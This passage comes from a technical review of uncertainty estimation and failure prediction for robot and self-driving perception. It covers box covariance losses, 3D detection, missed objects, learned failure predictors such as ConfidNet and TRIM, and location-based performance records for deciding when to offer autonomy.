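Harakeh and Waslander also object to the spatial part of PDQ. With equal covariances, a box 15 pixels too small on every side scored 51.9%, while one 14 pixels too large scored 50.0%, although its error was smaller. A single example does not prove that a scoring rule is improper, since proper rules can also rank two imperfect predictions differently. But favoring small boxes is a problem for the delivery robot, which would overestimate the distance to a pedestrian whose box is too short. PDQ is also not straightforward to extend to three-dimensional boxes, according to *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020).

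### How the training loss affects box uncertainty

Harakeh and Waslander trained variance heads on three detectors, DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, and compared the Gaussian negative log-likelihood with the *energy score*. The energy score draws $M$ random boxes $z_i$ from the predicted distribution and compares them with the true box $z$:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\lVert z_i-z\rVert-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert.$$

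The first term is the average distance to the true box. The second subtracts half the average distance between samples, without which the best prediction would always have zero variance. Both losses are proper, but they penalise mistakes in the variance differently. For a single edge that is 2 pixels off, they are:

| Predicted standard deviation | Negative log-likelihood | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
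| 0.5 pixels | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 pixels | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 8 pixels | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 32 pixels | 3.5 | 7.5 |

The likelihood loss penalizes a standard deviation that is too small more heavily than one that is too large, so a network trained with it can avoid large losses by predicting wide distributions. DETR and RetinaNet predicted wide distributions even for well-placed boxes. Both train on many boxes that overlap poorly with the true ones, and Harakeh and Waslander found that the more such boxes a detector trained on, the wider its distributions became. Faster R-CNN trains on few of them and was hardly affected. The table shows the calibration error of the box coordinates on COCO.

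| Detector | Trained with likelihood | Trained with energy score |
|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.051 | 0.007 |
| RetinaNet | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Training with the energy score also gave DETR a higher mAP than likelihood training, 40.0% compared with 37.1%. However, for boxes with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, the wide distributions from likelihood training were better estimates. Harakeh and Waslander still favour the energy score because well-placed boxes outnumber these by about two to one. That ratio matters less for a monitor, which has to find the badly placed boxes, although a variance that is high for every box does not identify them either. Harakeh and Waslander recommend evaluating with both scores, since the energy score hardly differs between distributions that are all very narrow.

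RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN learn box positions mostly from examples with an IoU between 0.5 and 0.9. Because of this, their uncertainty fell as boxes got worse once the IoU dropped below 0.5, so a monitor could rate a very bad box as safer than a mediocre one. DETR trains on the whole range, and its uncertainty rose steadily with the error.

### Three-dimensional boxes

Self-driving cars usually need boxes in metres, with a centre, a size and a heading. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested a camera-based and a laser-based detector on the nuScenes driving data. They measured the gap between how often predicted intervals should contain the true value and how often they do, averaged over all confidence levels. The worst possible result is 50%. For the box centre, the gaps were:

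| Method | Camera | Laser |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, six passes | 35.9% | 31.6% |
| Ensemble of six | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Variance head, likelihood loss | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| Variance head, energy score | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| Variance head, likelihood loss, recalibrated | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Dropout and ensembles did poorly because the grouping step merged neighbouring objects, such as closely spaced traffic cones. The energy score was better for the laser detector but worse for the camera detector, so its advantage does not hold for every design. The recalibrated version also adjusts each variance according to how familiar the detector's internal features are. On artificially corrupted data, its gap grew to 3.5% for the camera and 4.0% for the laser.

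Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, obtain a 9 × 9 covariance for each box's centre, size, heading and velocity from an already trained laser detector, without changing its output. They make ten tiny random changes to the weights of its final layers and measure how each box responds. With the alarm threshold at the average uncertainty, the method flagged 40% of the inaccurate boxes, compared with about 10% for dropout. But the published figures imply that it also flagged about 36% of the accurate ones, so an alarm was only weak evidence that a box was wrong. Increasing the step size of the weight changes from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$ cut the share of inaccurate boxes flagged from 40% to 1%. The smaller step is close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, so numerical noise may have contributed to the result.

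### From a box to a range of positions

A planner needs estimates of how close an obstacle might be and how far it might extend into the robot's path. *An Uncertainty-aware DETR Enhancement Framework for Object Detection* (2025) calculates 95% intervals for the centre, width and height of each box, extending 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate. For a two-dimensional detector, these intervals are in pixels, so the robot has to convert them to distances.

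If an object of real height $H$ appears $h$ pixels tall to a camera with focal length $f$, its distance is $Z=fH/h$. A small error in the box height therefore gives

$$\sigma_Z\approx\frac{Z^2}{fH}\,\sigma_h,\qquad \sigma_h^2=\sigma_{\text{top}}^2+\sigma_{\text{bottom}}^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{top},\text{bottom}).$$

Suppose every edge has a standard deviation of 5 pixels and the errors are independent. Then $\sigma_h$ is 7.1 pixels, and for the 1.7 m pedestrian:

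| Distance | Box height | Standard deviation of distance | Standard deviation of a side edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 170 pixels | 0.25 m | 0.05 m |
| 12 m | 85 pixels | 1.0 m | 0.10 m |
| 24 m | 42.5 pixels | 4.0 m | 0.20 m |

The last column treats the distance as known. At 12 m, the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 14 m, and a cautious planner would use 10 m. The uncertainty in distance also depends on the covariance between the edges. If the top and bottom errors have a correlation of 0.8, the box tends to move as a whole, and the standard deviation of the distance at 12 m falls to 0.45 m. At a correlation of −0.8, it rises to 1.3 m. None of these figures includes uncertainty about the person's real height. At 6 m, a standard deviation of 0.1 m in height adds a standard deviation of 0.35 m in distance, more than the box contributes.

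A three-dimensional box needs no such conversion, but its heading affects how much room the object takes up. If the estimated heading of a 4.5 m long car is wrong by 10 degrees, the middle of its front end is about 0.4 m to the side of where the planner expects it.

### Objects without a box

The detector gives these variances only for the boxes it outputs, which creates the *missing-box problem*. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian, it outputs no box and no variance, so the robot receives the same output as for an empty pavement.

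Most evaluations of box uncertainty leave out missed objects, false detections or both. Harakeh and Waslander exclude missed objects, and Beemelmanns and colleagues check the variances only for boxes whose centre lies within 2 m of a real object. *RiO-DETRv2* (2026), a detector of rotated boxes, compares uncertainty with placement error only on matched detections, though it also checks its confidence scores on false detections. PDQ penalises missed objects, but improving the covariances does not reduce that penalty.

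One possible remedy is to keep boxes with lower confidence. Hall and colleagues lowered the threshold of a Faster R-CNN detector from 0.5 to 0.05 on 5,000 COCO images:

| Confidence threshold | Missed objects | False boxes per image | mAP | PDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 4 | 37.4% | 11.9% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 26 | 39.0% | 4.4% |

Each additional object found came with about 20 false boxes, so a robot that braked for every box would hardly move. Nearly a fifth of the objects still had no matching box.

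In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) choose the threshold on held-out images to limit an average error rate. The COCO images contained only about seven labelled objects on average, but DETR had to output 26 boxes per image to keep the share with fewer boxes than objects below about 2%. This criterion counts boxes without checking where they are, so 26 boxes on parked cars would satisfy it even if none covered a pedestrian in the image. The method also assumes that the detector proposes enough boxes, because no threshold can recover an object for which it proposes none.

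Another remedy is to estimate the chance of an object everywhere in the image. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, train a network to output an intensity $\lambda$ at every pixel, which is the expected number of object centres per unit area. Under their model, a Poisson point process, the probability that a region $A$ contains no object centre is

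$$P(A\text{ is empty})=\exp\Big(-\int_A\lambda(\xi)\,d\xi\Big).$$

If the intensity over the robot's path adds up to 0.05 expected object centres, the path has a 95% probability of containing none. The training loss is the total intensity over the image minus the sum of the log intensities at the real object centres. It therefore penalises low intensity where there is an object, whether or not a box would have appeared there.

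They tested the probabilities on random regions of street scenes. For regions of 1,000 pixels, the calibration error was 0.003, compared with 0.22 for a network of the same design that labels each pixel as road or not. The second network did badly because multiplying the probabilities of many pixels, as if they were independent, makes almost any region look occupied. However, a low calibration error is easy to achieve on small regions. In a two-megapixel image with 20 objects, a random region of this size contains a centre only about 1% of the time, so always giving a 99% probability that the region is empty would also be well calibrated. The first network did better than that, since its probabilities roughly matched the observed frequencies across the whole range.

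A region that contains no object's centre can still contain part of a lorry. When Riedlinger and colleagues included the predicted widths and heights to account for this, the calibration error rose to 0.08. The model also detected objects less accurately than Faster R-CNN, with an mAP of 49% to 55% compared with 59%.

An intensity map gives the robot a probability that an object is present in an area without a box, which a conventional detector does not. But the map can also miss objects. Riedlinger and colleagues describe its uncertainty as aleatoric, and say it would have to be combined with another method to cover epistemic uncertainty. If the training images never showed a thin chain across a path, the network may give the chain the same low intensity as empty pavement. A separate model can also score areas without boxes, but it must be trained on examples of objects the detector missed.

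## Models trained to predict another model's failures

A failure predictor can take as input the camera image, the primary network's output, or the primary network's *activations*, which are the numbers its internal layers compute.

Most studies of failure predictors report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*). This is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

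### Predictors that use only the image

*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) presented ALERT, an early predictor of this kind. ALERT describes each image with 14 standard sets of features, such as colours, textures, edge directions and scene layout. A support vector machine then predicts whether the vision system will fail or, when success is a matter of degree, how accurate it will be. Zhang and colleagues used the same features for systems that label every pixel of an image, locate the vanishing points of a room, or predict how well people will remember a picture. For each system, they trained ALERT on half the images and tested it on the other half.

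To test ALERT, researchers sorted the test images by predicted reliability, discarded those with the lowest scores, and measured the vision system's accuracy on the rest. ALERT did significantly better than discarding images at random, but the vision system's own confidence measure often did better than ALERT. Adding the two scores beat using either alone, so ALERT's score contained information that the confidence measure lacked. ALERT helped less with the memorability system, which already used many of the same features.

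Zhang and colleagues also gave each system one point for a right answer, minus half a point for a wrong one, and nothing for declining to answer. They report that ALERT raised scores up to sevenfold, but this does not fit their stated settings. If 65% of the answers are right, a system that always answers earns 0.475 points per image. One that declined exactly when it would have been wrong would earn 0.65, only 1.4 times as much.

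Daftry and colleagues replaced the hand-designed features with learned ones for their forest drone. Their network has two streams, each with five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. One stream takes a single frame, and the other takes *optical flow*, a map of how far each pixel has moved between successive frames, which makes sudden rotations easy to detect. Another layer merges the two streams, and a linear support vector machine turns the merged features into a failure score.

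The data set contained 60,000 forest images from summer and winter, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. The researchers kept continuous sequences together, because a random split would have put nearly identical neighbouring frames in both sets. To reduce overfitting, they first trained the single-frame stream on ImageNet photographs and the motion stream on videos of human actions.

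The predictor ranked the drone's depth maps better than an error proxy, the average variance that the depth system assigned to its pixels. The comparison also covered two other depth systems, a convolutional network and a non-linear regression method. The regression method had larger errors, and its variance ranked images little better than chance, while the trained predictor still worked well.

In flight tests at 1.5 m/s, Daftry and colleagues measured how far the drone flew before the pilot had to prevent a crash. With the predictor, it averaged more than 1,000 m, or about 11 minutes, between interventions. This was farther than without the predictor, especially among dense trees. But the flights tested the predictor and the emergency manoeuvre together. Without a comparison drone that made the same manoeuvre in response to high depth variance, they do not show how much of the improvement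 came from the trained predictor. The researchers also could not check whether individual alarms were correct, because they had no ground truth for these flights, but the alarms came during overexposure, fast rotation and flight over open ground, all plausible causes of failure.

### Learning how confident a classifier should be

A classifier's usual confidence score is its highest class probability. Suppose the delivery robot's classifier gives a probability of 60% to a bollard, 35% to a pedestrian and 5% to a clear path, and the object is a pedestrian. The confidence score is 60%, although the classifier is wrong. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Corbière, Thome and colleagues propose using the probability of the true class instead, which here is 35%.

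If this *true-class probability* is above 1/2, no other class can have a higher probability, so the classifier must be right. If it is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher probability, so the classifier must be wrong. Between these limits, the classifier may be right or wrong. With three classes, this range is 1/3 to 1/2.

A working robot doesn't know the true class, so a second network has to estimate this probability. Corbière and colleagues call theirs ConfidNet. It takes the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer and passes them through five further layers to produce a number $\hat c$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

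$$\big(\hat c(x)-p(y^*\mid x)\big)^2,$$

where $p(y^*\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class $y^*$. They then fine-tune a separate copy of the classifier's feature layers for ConfidNet, which leaves the classifier's own answers unchanged.

The learned confidence ranked errors only slightly better than the ordinary score. The table gives the AUROC on handwritten digits (with simple networks), two sets of small photographs, and road scenes in which the network labels every pixel.

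| Data | Highest class probability | Monte Carlo dropout | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.978 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.863 |
| Road scenes | 0.844 | 0.846 | 0.850 |

An accurate classifier makes few errors on its training images, so the confidence network has few errors to learn from. On the 100-class photographs, the classifier was right on 95.6% of the training images but only 66.0% of the validation images. Training the confidence network on images the classifier has not seen gives it more typical errors, but setting aside many images for this makes the classifier worse. When Corbière and colleagues set aside 10% of the images, the results improved slightly for the 100-class photographs and got worse on every other dataset. For digits, the average precision in finding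 errors fell from 57% to 33%.

The true-class probability makes better use of scarce errors because it gives every image a graded target. For example, a correct answer given with 55% probability has a much lower target than one given with 99%. With right-or-wrong labels, the average precision on the 10-class photographs fell from 49.9% to 48.0%. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) found that adding layers to the confidence network, ConfidNet, made no difference.

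### Predictors that read a detector's activations

*Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) trains a small network to predict whether a Faster R-CNN detector's accuracy on an image is below a threshold. The accuracy measure, mAP, accounts for missed objects, false boxes and badly placed boxes. The small network's input is the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each *channel* in the detector's last convolutional layer. A channel is a map of where in the image a learned pattern occurs.

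They compared these features with the average confidence of the detected boxes and with features from an outside network trained to classify objects or scenes, which serves as an image-only predictor. The table gives the AUROC for a smaller and a larger detector on KITTI and on BDD100K, a larger and more varied set of driving images. The outside-network column shows the result for the better of two networks.

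| Data and detector | Average confidence | Outside image network | Detector's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, smaller | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| KITTI, larger | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| BDD100K, smaller | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| BDD100K, larger | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The detector's activations gave the best results, but the comparison favours them because the researchers summarised the outside network's channels by their means only. When they summarised the detector's channels the same way, the activations' scores fell to 0.88, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78, and the outside network did slightly better for the larger detector on KITTI. The image alone therefore contained much of the information needed to predict these failures.

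When Rahman and colleagues trained the detector and predictor on one data set and tested them on the other, the AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.86 and was much lower when the test images came from KITTI. In *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), they used one data set to train the detector, another to train the predictor and a third for testing. They also predicted the detector's accuracy over ten frames at a time, because small changes in viewpoint can make single-frame accuracy jump.

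The new predictor combined features from several layers and assigned each group of frames to one of five accuracy bands. For Faster R-CNN, it chose the wrong band in 18% to 35% of cases, compared with 36% to 44% for a predictor using only the last layer. A third predictor, which used statistics of the output boxes, was wrong in 39% to 59% of cases.

In *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026), the predictor learns which of the detector's layers to use. The method, Layer Feature Attention, averages each channel in four stages of the detector and converts the averages into four vectors of equal length, one per stage. A single transformer block then combines the vectors, giving more weight to those that help predict an error. An image counts as a failure if the detector misses at least one object. The predictor trains on images that were not used to train the detector, which stays fixed.

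The table compares this method's AUROC with those of predictors trained on the last layer alone or on the detector's confidence scores. The last two columns give miss rates at the chosen thresholds.

| Data and detector | Confidence scores | Last layer | Four stages | Miss rate, last layer | Miss rate, four stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 6% | 21% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 20% | 20% |
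| BDD100K, DETR | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 33% | 13% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 4% | 3% |

Using four stages gave the highest AUROC in all four cases, although on BDD100K with DETR the gain over confidence scores was less than 0.01. On KITTI with DETR, the new method ranked images better overall than the last-layer predictor but missed more than three times as many failures. Keser and Knoll do not report false-alarm rates at these thresholds, so an engineer cannot choose between the two monitors from the miss rates alone.

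The learned weights differed between data sets. For Faster R-CNN, the second stage had the most weight on KITTI and the third on BDD100K. Averaging the four stages equally gave an AUROC of 0.82 on KITTI, compared with 0.79 for the last layer and 0.84 for the learned weights, so more than half of the improvement came from using several layers.

TRIM, the monitor for laser scans by Yatbaz and colleagues, also uses the recent past. For each channel, it records the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses two stages of the detector, which gives 1,920 numbers per scan. A small convolutional network then processes the current scan and the three before it, which together cover 1.5 seconds. The researchers trained it on about 22,500 scans, of which 3,040 contained a missed road user, and tested it on 6,019 scans from other drives.

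The AUROC was 0.686 with one scan and 0.704 with four. The two versions were otherwise identical, so the gain came from the temporal context. In a separate test with a larger set of features, most of the gain came from the first additional scan, with the AUROC rising from 0.679 with one scan to 0.694 with two and only 0.697 with eight.

The monitor could also predict failures in advance. With the larger feature set, it scored 0.697 at half a second ahead and 0.687 at 1.5 seconds ahead. These scores may partly reflect failures that had already begun, because a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van is often still hidden half a second later.

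Predictors trained on few failures can also vary greatly between training runs. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) reports training an activation-based predictor three times with different random starting weights. The AUROCs were 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96, the second no better than guessing. The paper's comparison with other methods is doubtful, because its AUROC for the highest class probability is only 0.505. Corbière and colleagues found 0.915 for the same method on the same 10-class photographs, though with a different classifier.

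### Why confidence can rank failures backwards

In the TRIM experiments, the detector's highest confidence score ranked failures worse than chance, probably because scans with a missed object tend to be more crowded. If a detector misses each object 5% of the time and gives each object a score above 0.9 30% of the time, independently of the others, then adding objects to a scan raises both the chance of a miss and the chance that the highest score is above 0.9.

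| Objects in the scan | Chance of missing at least one | Chance that at least one scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 66% |
| 15 | 54% | 99.5% |

A crowded scan is more likely to contain a missed object and more likely to have a high maximum score. A monitor that uses a high maximum score as a sign of safety will therefore tend to rate crowded scans as safe. When Yatbaz and colleagues averaged this score over four scans, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.436 to 0.423.

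The number of objects explains the results of Rahman and colleagues less directly, because they averaged the confidence scores instead of taking the highest. Low average confidence was a sign of success on KITTI but of failure on BDD100K, so an engineer who decided in advance which of the two it indicated would have been wrong on one data set.

A score that ranks failures backwards still contains information, because reversing it turns an AUROC of 0.32 into 0.68. Rahman and colleagues also tried the number of confident boxes as a risk score, which had an AUROC of 0.128 for the smaller KITTI detector. Reversing that score would have raised it to 0.87, close to the trained predictor's 0.90, but on BDD100K the reversed score would have reached only 0.63. A trained predictor learns the direction from labelled failures, but it may also learn a shortcut, such as the number of objects, that may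 not work elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues provide further evidence that a trained model can predict failures from a network's outputs better than a fixed confidence rule can. They applied classifiers for visual attributes, such as whether a person is wearing sunglasses, to categories absent from the classifiers' training data. For each attribute, they trained a failure predictor whose only inputs were the attribute classifiers' outputs. On most data sets, these predictors worked significantly better than raw confidence.

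### A trained predictor and an ensemble on stereo depth

Rabiee and Biswas compared three ways to predict the failures of GA-Net, a deep network that estimates depth from a pair of cameras. One was a separate, smaller network trained to predict failures. The other two were error proxies: an ensemble of three GA-Nets, and Monte Carlo dropout with three passes. They ran the comparison in a simulated city, where the true depth of every pixel is known, and counted an error above 1 m as a failure.

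The ensemble and dropout each produce a standard deviation, which the researchers converted to a failure probability by assuming Gaussian errors. They tested one version with the standard deviation unchanged and another with a constant variance added. They tuned that constant on the training data, so the second version also needed true depths, though only for this step.

The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The known environment is the training city, but on new routes. The unseen environment is a simulated residential neighbourhood.

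| Method | F1, known | Log-likelihood loss, known | F1, unseen | Log-likelihood loss, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor | 0.69 | −0.87 | 0.65 | −0.81 |
| Ensemble, tuned | 0.72 | −0.82 | 0.72 | −0.77 |
| Ensemble, untuned | 0.62 | −0.62 | 0.49 | −0.53 |
| Dropout, tuned | 0.63 | −0.79 | 0.67 | −0.75 |
| Dropout, untuned | 0.49 | −0.62 | 0.49 | −0.53 |

In both environments, the trained predictor had the best likelihood and the tuned ensemble had the best F1 score. Tuned dropout also had a higher F1 score than the trained predictor in the unseen neighbourhood. Rabiee and Biswas attribute the likelihood result to training the predictor directly on the distribution of errors. In the unseen neighbourhood, averaging three trained predictors gave almost the same likelihood as using one, and a slightly lower F1 score of 0.64.

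Untuned dropout flagged almost nothing, yet its published recall in the known environment is 0.50. This makes sense if the scores are averages over the two classes: a monitor that never raises an alarm has a recall of 0% for failures and 100% for successes. Its F1 score of 0.4937 would then be half the F1 score for successes, which implies that failures made up about 2.5% of the pixels. With that figure, one can estimate how often each method raised an alarm:

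| Method | Failures flagged, known | False alarms, known | Failures flagged, unseen | False alarms, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor | 80% | 5.5% | 74% | 11% |
| Ensemble, tuned | 74% | 4% | 72% | 6% |
| Dropout, tuned | 67% | 7% | 72% | 9% |

In the known environment, the trained predictor flagged more failures than the ensemble but also more correct pixels, so the difference may be due only to their thresholds. In the unseen neighbourhood, it flagged about the same share of failures as the ensemble but had nearly twice the false-alarm rate. Because failures were rare, most alarms were false for every method. Even in the known environment, only about 27% of the pixels the trained predictor flagged were real failures, compared with 33% for the ensemble.

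The error proxies might have done better with more samples. For Gaussian outputs, a variance estimated from $n$ samples has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(n-1)}$. This is 100% for three samples and 26% for 30, so three dropout passes give a very noisy estimate for each pixel. The ensemble also had fewer than the usual five networks.

More samples would also take more time. The trained predictor took 17 ms per image and 17 MB of memory, while each alternative took 245 ms and 222 MB. The paper describes the predictor as more than 15 times faster, but the robot also has to run GA-Net once to get a depth map. If one pass takes a third of 245 ms, GA-Net and the predictor together take about 99 ms, about 2.5 times as fast as the ensemble.

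### Whether judging an image is easier than interpreting it

The argument for image-only predictors is that recognising a difficult image is easier than interpreting it correctly. Rabiee and Biswas give the example of an image too dark for reliable depth estimation, where the predictor only has to recognise that the information is missing. Their small network also learned that foliage, traffic lights and the edges of cars tend to cause depth errors, which doesn't require knowing the distance to any of them.

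Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why a second model may be able to predict the first one's errors even when better training could not have prevented them. First, some vision systems do not learn from data at all. Second, when there are many possible outputs, ruling one out does little to identify the right one. For example, a warning that the delivery robot's estimate of 7 m is wrong does not reveal that there is a chain at 3 m.

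The objection is stronger for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a classifier reports only whether a pedestrian is present, and a predictor identifies a group of images on which the classifier is usually wrong. Reversing the classifier's answer on those images would make it more accurate. If the classifier already makes full use of the available information, no such group exists, and the failure probability never exceeds 50%. A predictor can still be useful then, because a robot should stop at a much lower probability of failure if a collision could cause serious harm.

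The dark image is also a favourable example. A clear photograph of a thin chain contains the information needed to detect it, but the primary network has overlooked the chain. To predict that failure, the second model must either detect the chain or learn that gateways of this kind often have one. Rabiee and Biswas limit their argument to uncertainty that more training data could not remove, which excludes the chain. Overlooked objects can be hard to predict even with access to the detector's activations. TRIM, which has that access, reaches an AUROC of 0.704.

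### Early warnings and retraining

An image-only predictor can run before the primary network, so the robot can skip a bad image without processing it further. It can also monitor a detector whose supplier does not give access to its activations, or a classical algorithm that has no activations. But it must extract its own visual features. The predictor by Daftry and colleagues, for example, needs optical flow for every frame.

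Activation-based predictors reuse features that the primary network has already computed. They must wait for the layers they read, but not necessarily for the detector's output. TRIM worked best with two early and intermediate stages, and adding a later one lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.692. Its final network takes 0.16 ms on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to collect the statistics.

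Both kinds of predictor learn the mistakes of a particular primary network, so both can become outdated when engineers update that network. Rabiee and Biswas expect that a small update will not change the errors much, so fine-tuning the existing predictor will be enough.

An activation-based predictor is more sensitive to changes in the primary network because its inputs change as well. If engineers retrain the primary network from new random weights, a channel that used to respond to wheels may respond to foliage instead. The old predictor would then be unreliable until they retrained it too. An image-only predictor would still receive the same kind of input, so it would remain useful to the extent that the new network failed on the same images. It can also use image details that are missing from the primary network's features and therefore unavailable to an activation-based predictor.

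## Predicting performance from place and past experience

An image-based predictor can warn a robot only after the robot has reached the difficult place and taken an image. A robot that repeats a route could get an earlier warning from its own history there. In *Learn from experience*, Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) assume that the same place, under similar driving conditions, leads to similar perception results. Some causes of failure do stay in the same place. On their test route, a bicycle rack kept producing false pedestrian detections, and images were often too dark at the entrance to a tunnel and too bright at the exit.

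The *performance record* predicts a pedestrian detector's failures mainly from location. It treats the detector as a black box, so it doesn't need the detector's activations or confidence scores.

### Counting successes at each location

The detector has an unknown success rate $\theta$ at each location. Every correct detection there counts as a success, and every false detection or missed pedestrian counts as a failure. Before any observations, all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After $k$ successes in $n$ observations, the record is a *Beta distribution*:

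$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\ 1+n-k).$$

The robot calculates the probability $p$ that $\theta$ is below a threshold, here 0.6. It then applies the expected-loss rule to decide whether to offer autonomy or leave a human driver in control. If the loss from wrongly offering autonomy is three times the loss from wrongly denying it, the robot offers autonomy only when $p$ is below 25%. If the two losses are equal, the limit is 50%.

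| Record | Chance that $\theta$ is below 0.6 | Equal costs | Three-to-one costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No observations | 60% | deny | deny |
| 1 success in 1 | 36% | offer | deny |
| 2 successes in 2 | 22% | offer | offer |
| 5 successes in 8 | 48% | offer | deny |
| 6 successes in 8 | 23% | offer | offer |

This rule tests whether the detector's overall success rate at that location is high enough, not whether its next detection will be right. After six successes in eight, the expected success rate is 0.7, so the next detection has a 30% chance of being wrong. Applying the same losses directly to that chance gives an expected loss of 0.9 for offering autonomy and 0.7 for denying it, so the decision changes to denying autonomy. A higher threshold would reduce the conflict, and Gurău and colleagues suggest that higher thresholds may be preferable in practice.

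The definition of an observation also leaves out cases where there are no pedestrians and the detector correctly finds none. A quiet street where the detector has never made a mistake could therefore keep its starting value of 60%, and the robot would not drive there.

### Eight drives through Milton Keynes

Gurău and colleagues drove one route in Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months, covering 60 km and collecting about 70,000 images. They tested on each drive using records from the others, with laser detections as substitute ground truth. One of the two pedestrian detectors was MS-CNN, a convolutional network, and the other was an older detector built on an SVM.

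Two kinds of record were compared for predicting a robot's performance from past experience. The location record uses all past observations made within a set distance of a place, as measured by GPS, so the robot can compute it before leaving the depot. The appearance record uses a camera-based localisation system to find earlier images that match the current one, and counts only the observations from those images. At night, for example, it can leave out observations made in daylight. But it requires the current image, so the robot loses most of the advance warning.

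The table shows results calculated from the published error rates, using a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 1 for each wrong denial and 3 for each wrong offer. A frame has an error if it contains at least one false or missed detection.

| Detector and record | Frames with autonomy offered | Share of those with an error | Cost per 100 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, location | 2% | 24% | 56 |
| SVM, appearance | 24% | 26% | 57 |
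| MS-CNN, location | 7% | 35% | 52 |
| MS-CNN, appearance | 18% | 41% | 61 |

(For the first row, the paper prints 6.57% as the share with autonomy offered, the same as with equal costs, but its other figures imply about 2%.)

Leaving the driver in control everywhere would have incurred a penalty of 57 with the SVM detector and 49 with MS-CNN, so neither kind of record clearly improved on that policy at these settings. This is partly because the threshold accepts success rates that are too low for the three-to-one penalties. The labels may also have contributed, since the researchers suspect that MS-CNN found some pedestrians that the laser missed.

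Gurău and colleagues report that both kinds of record led to fewer mistakes than always or never offering autonomy when wrongly offering and wrongly withholding it are weighted equally. This result also depends on the threshold. At 0.6 with the SVM detector, the location record led to a wrong decision on 53% of frames and the appearance record on 40%, compared with 43% for always offering autonomy.

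Comparing the two records is fairer when the robot offers autonomy equally often with each. With the SVM detector and autonomy offered on 50% of the route, matching by appearance reduced wrong offers from 18.4% to 15.9% and wrong denials from 19.1% to 17.3%. It reduced wrong offers from 13.0% to 12.6% at 30% autonomy, and from 33.1% to 29.4% at 70%. Matching by appearance did better at all three levels, but the sizes of the differences are doubtful. The figures imply that between 39% and 51% of frames were error-free, compared with 57% in the main results, and this share should not depend on how often the robot offers autonomy.

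### How much a repeated observation adds

*Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) supports the premise more directly with a robot experiment. Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues sent a four-legged robot back six times to each of eight viewpoints where a person could see a chair, stool or traffic cone. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checked whether the object was there. Consecutive visits had the same outcome 90% of the time, compared with about 50% if outcomes had been independent with the same overall miss rate. The model missed the object on 87% of visits after a miss, but on only 5.9% of visits after a detection. The researchers chose the viewpoints deliberately, all in one indoor space, so these percentages may not apply elsewhere.

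The experiment can't distinguish a lasting problem with a viewpoint, which a performance record should capture, from a temporary cause shared by visits close together in time. The difference matters because the Beta formula assumes that observations are independent given the success rate. Suppose the delivery robot correctly detects one well-lit pedestrian in eight successive frames. Counting them as eight successes leaves a 1% chance that the success rate is below 0.6. Counting them as one success leaves a 36% chance, and with a three-to-one loss ratio the robot should still deny autonomy. Shrote and colleagues count repeated misses from nearly the same position and heading only once, and a performance record could do the same with successes.

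### Choosing a route by predicted failures

A robot that expects a failure can also take another route. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) uses a map of places joined by edges. Each edge has a travel time and a probability for each class of failure. Collisions are catastrophic failures, while stopping for an obstacle that isn't there is a failure from which a person can rescue the robot.

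Suppose the delivery robot can take a 60-second passage with glass doors, where it has a 20% chance of getting stuck, or a 90-second detour with a 1% chance. If a rescue takes five minutes, the expected times are 60 + 0.2 × 300 = 120 seconds and 90 + 0.01 × 300 = 93 seconds, so the planner chooses the detour.

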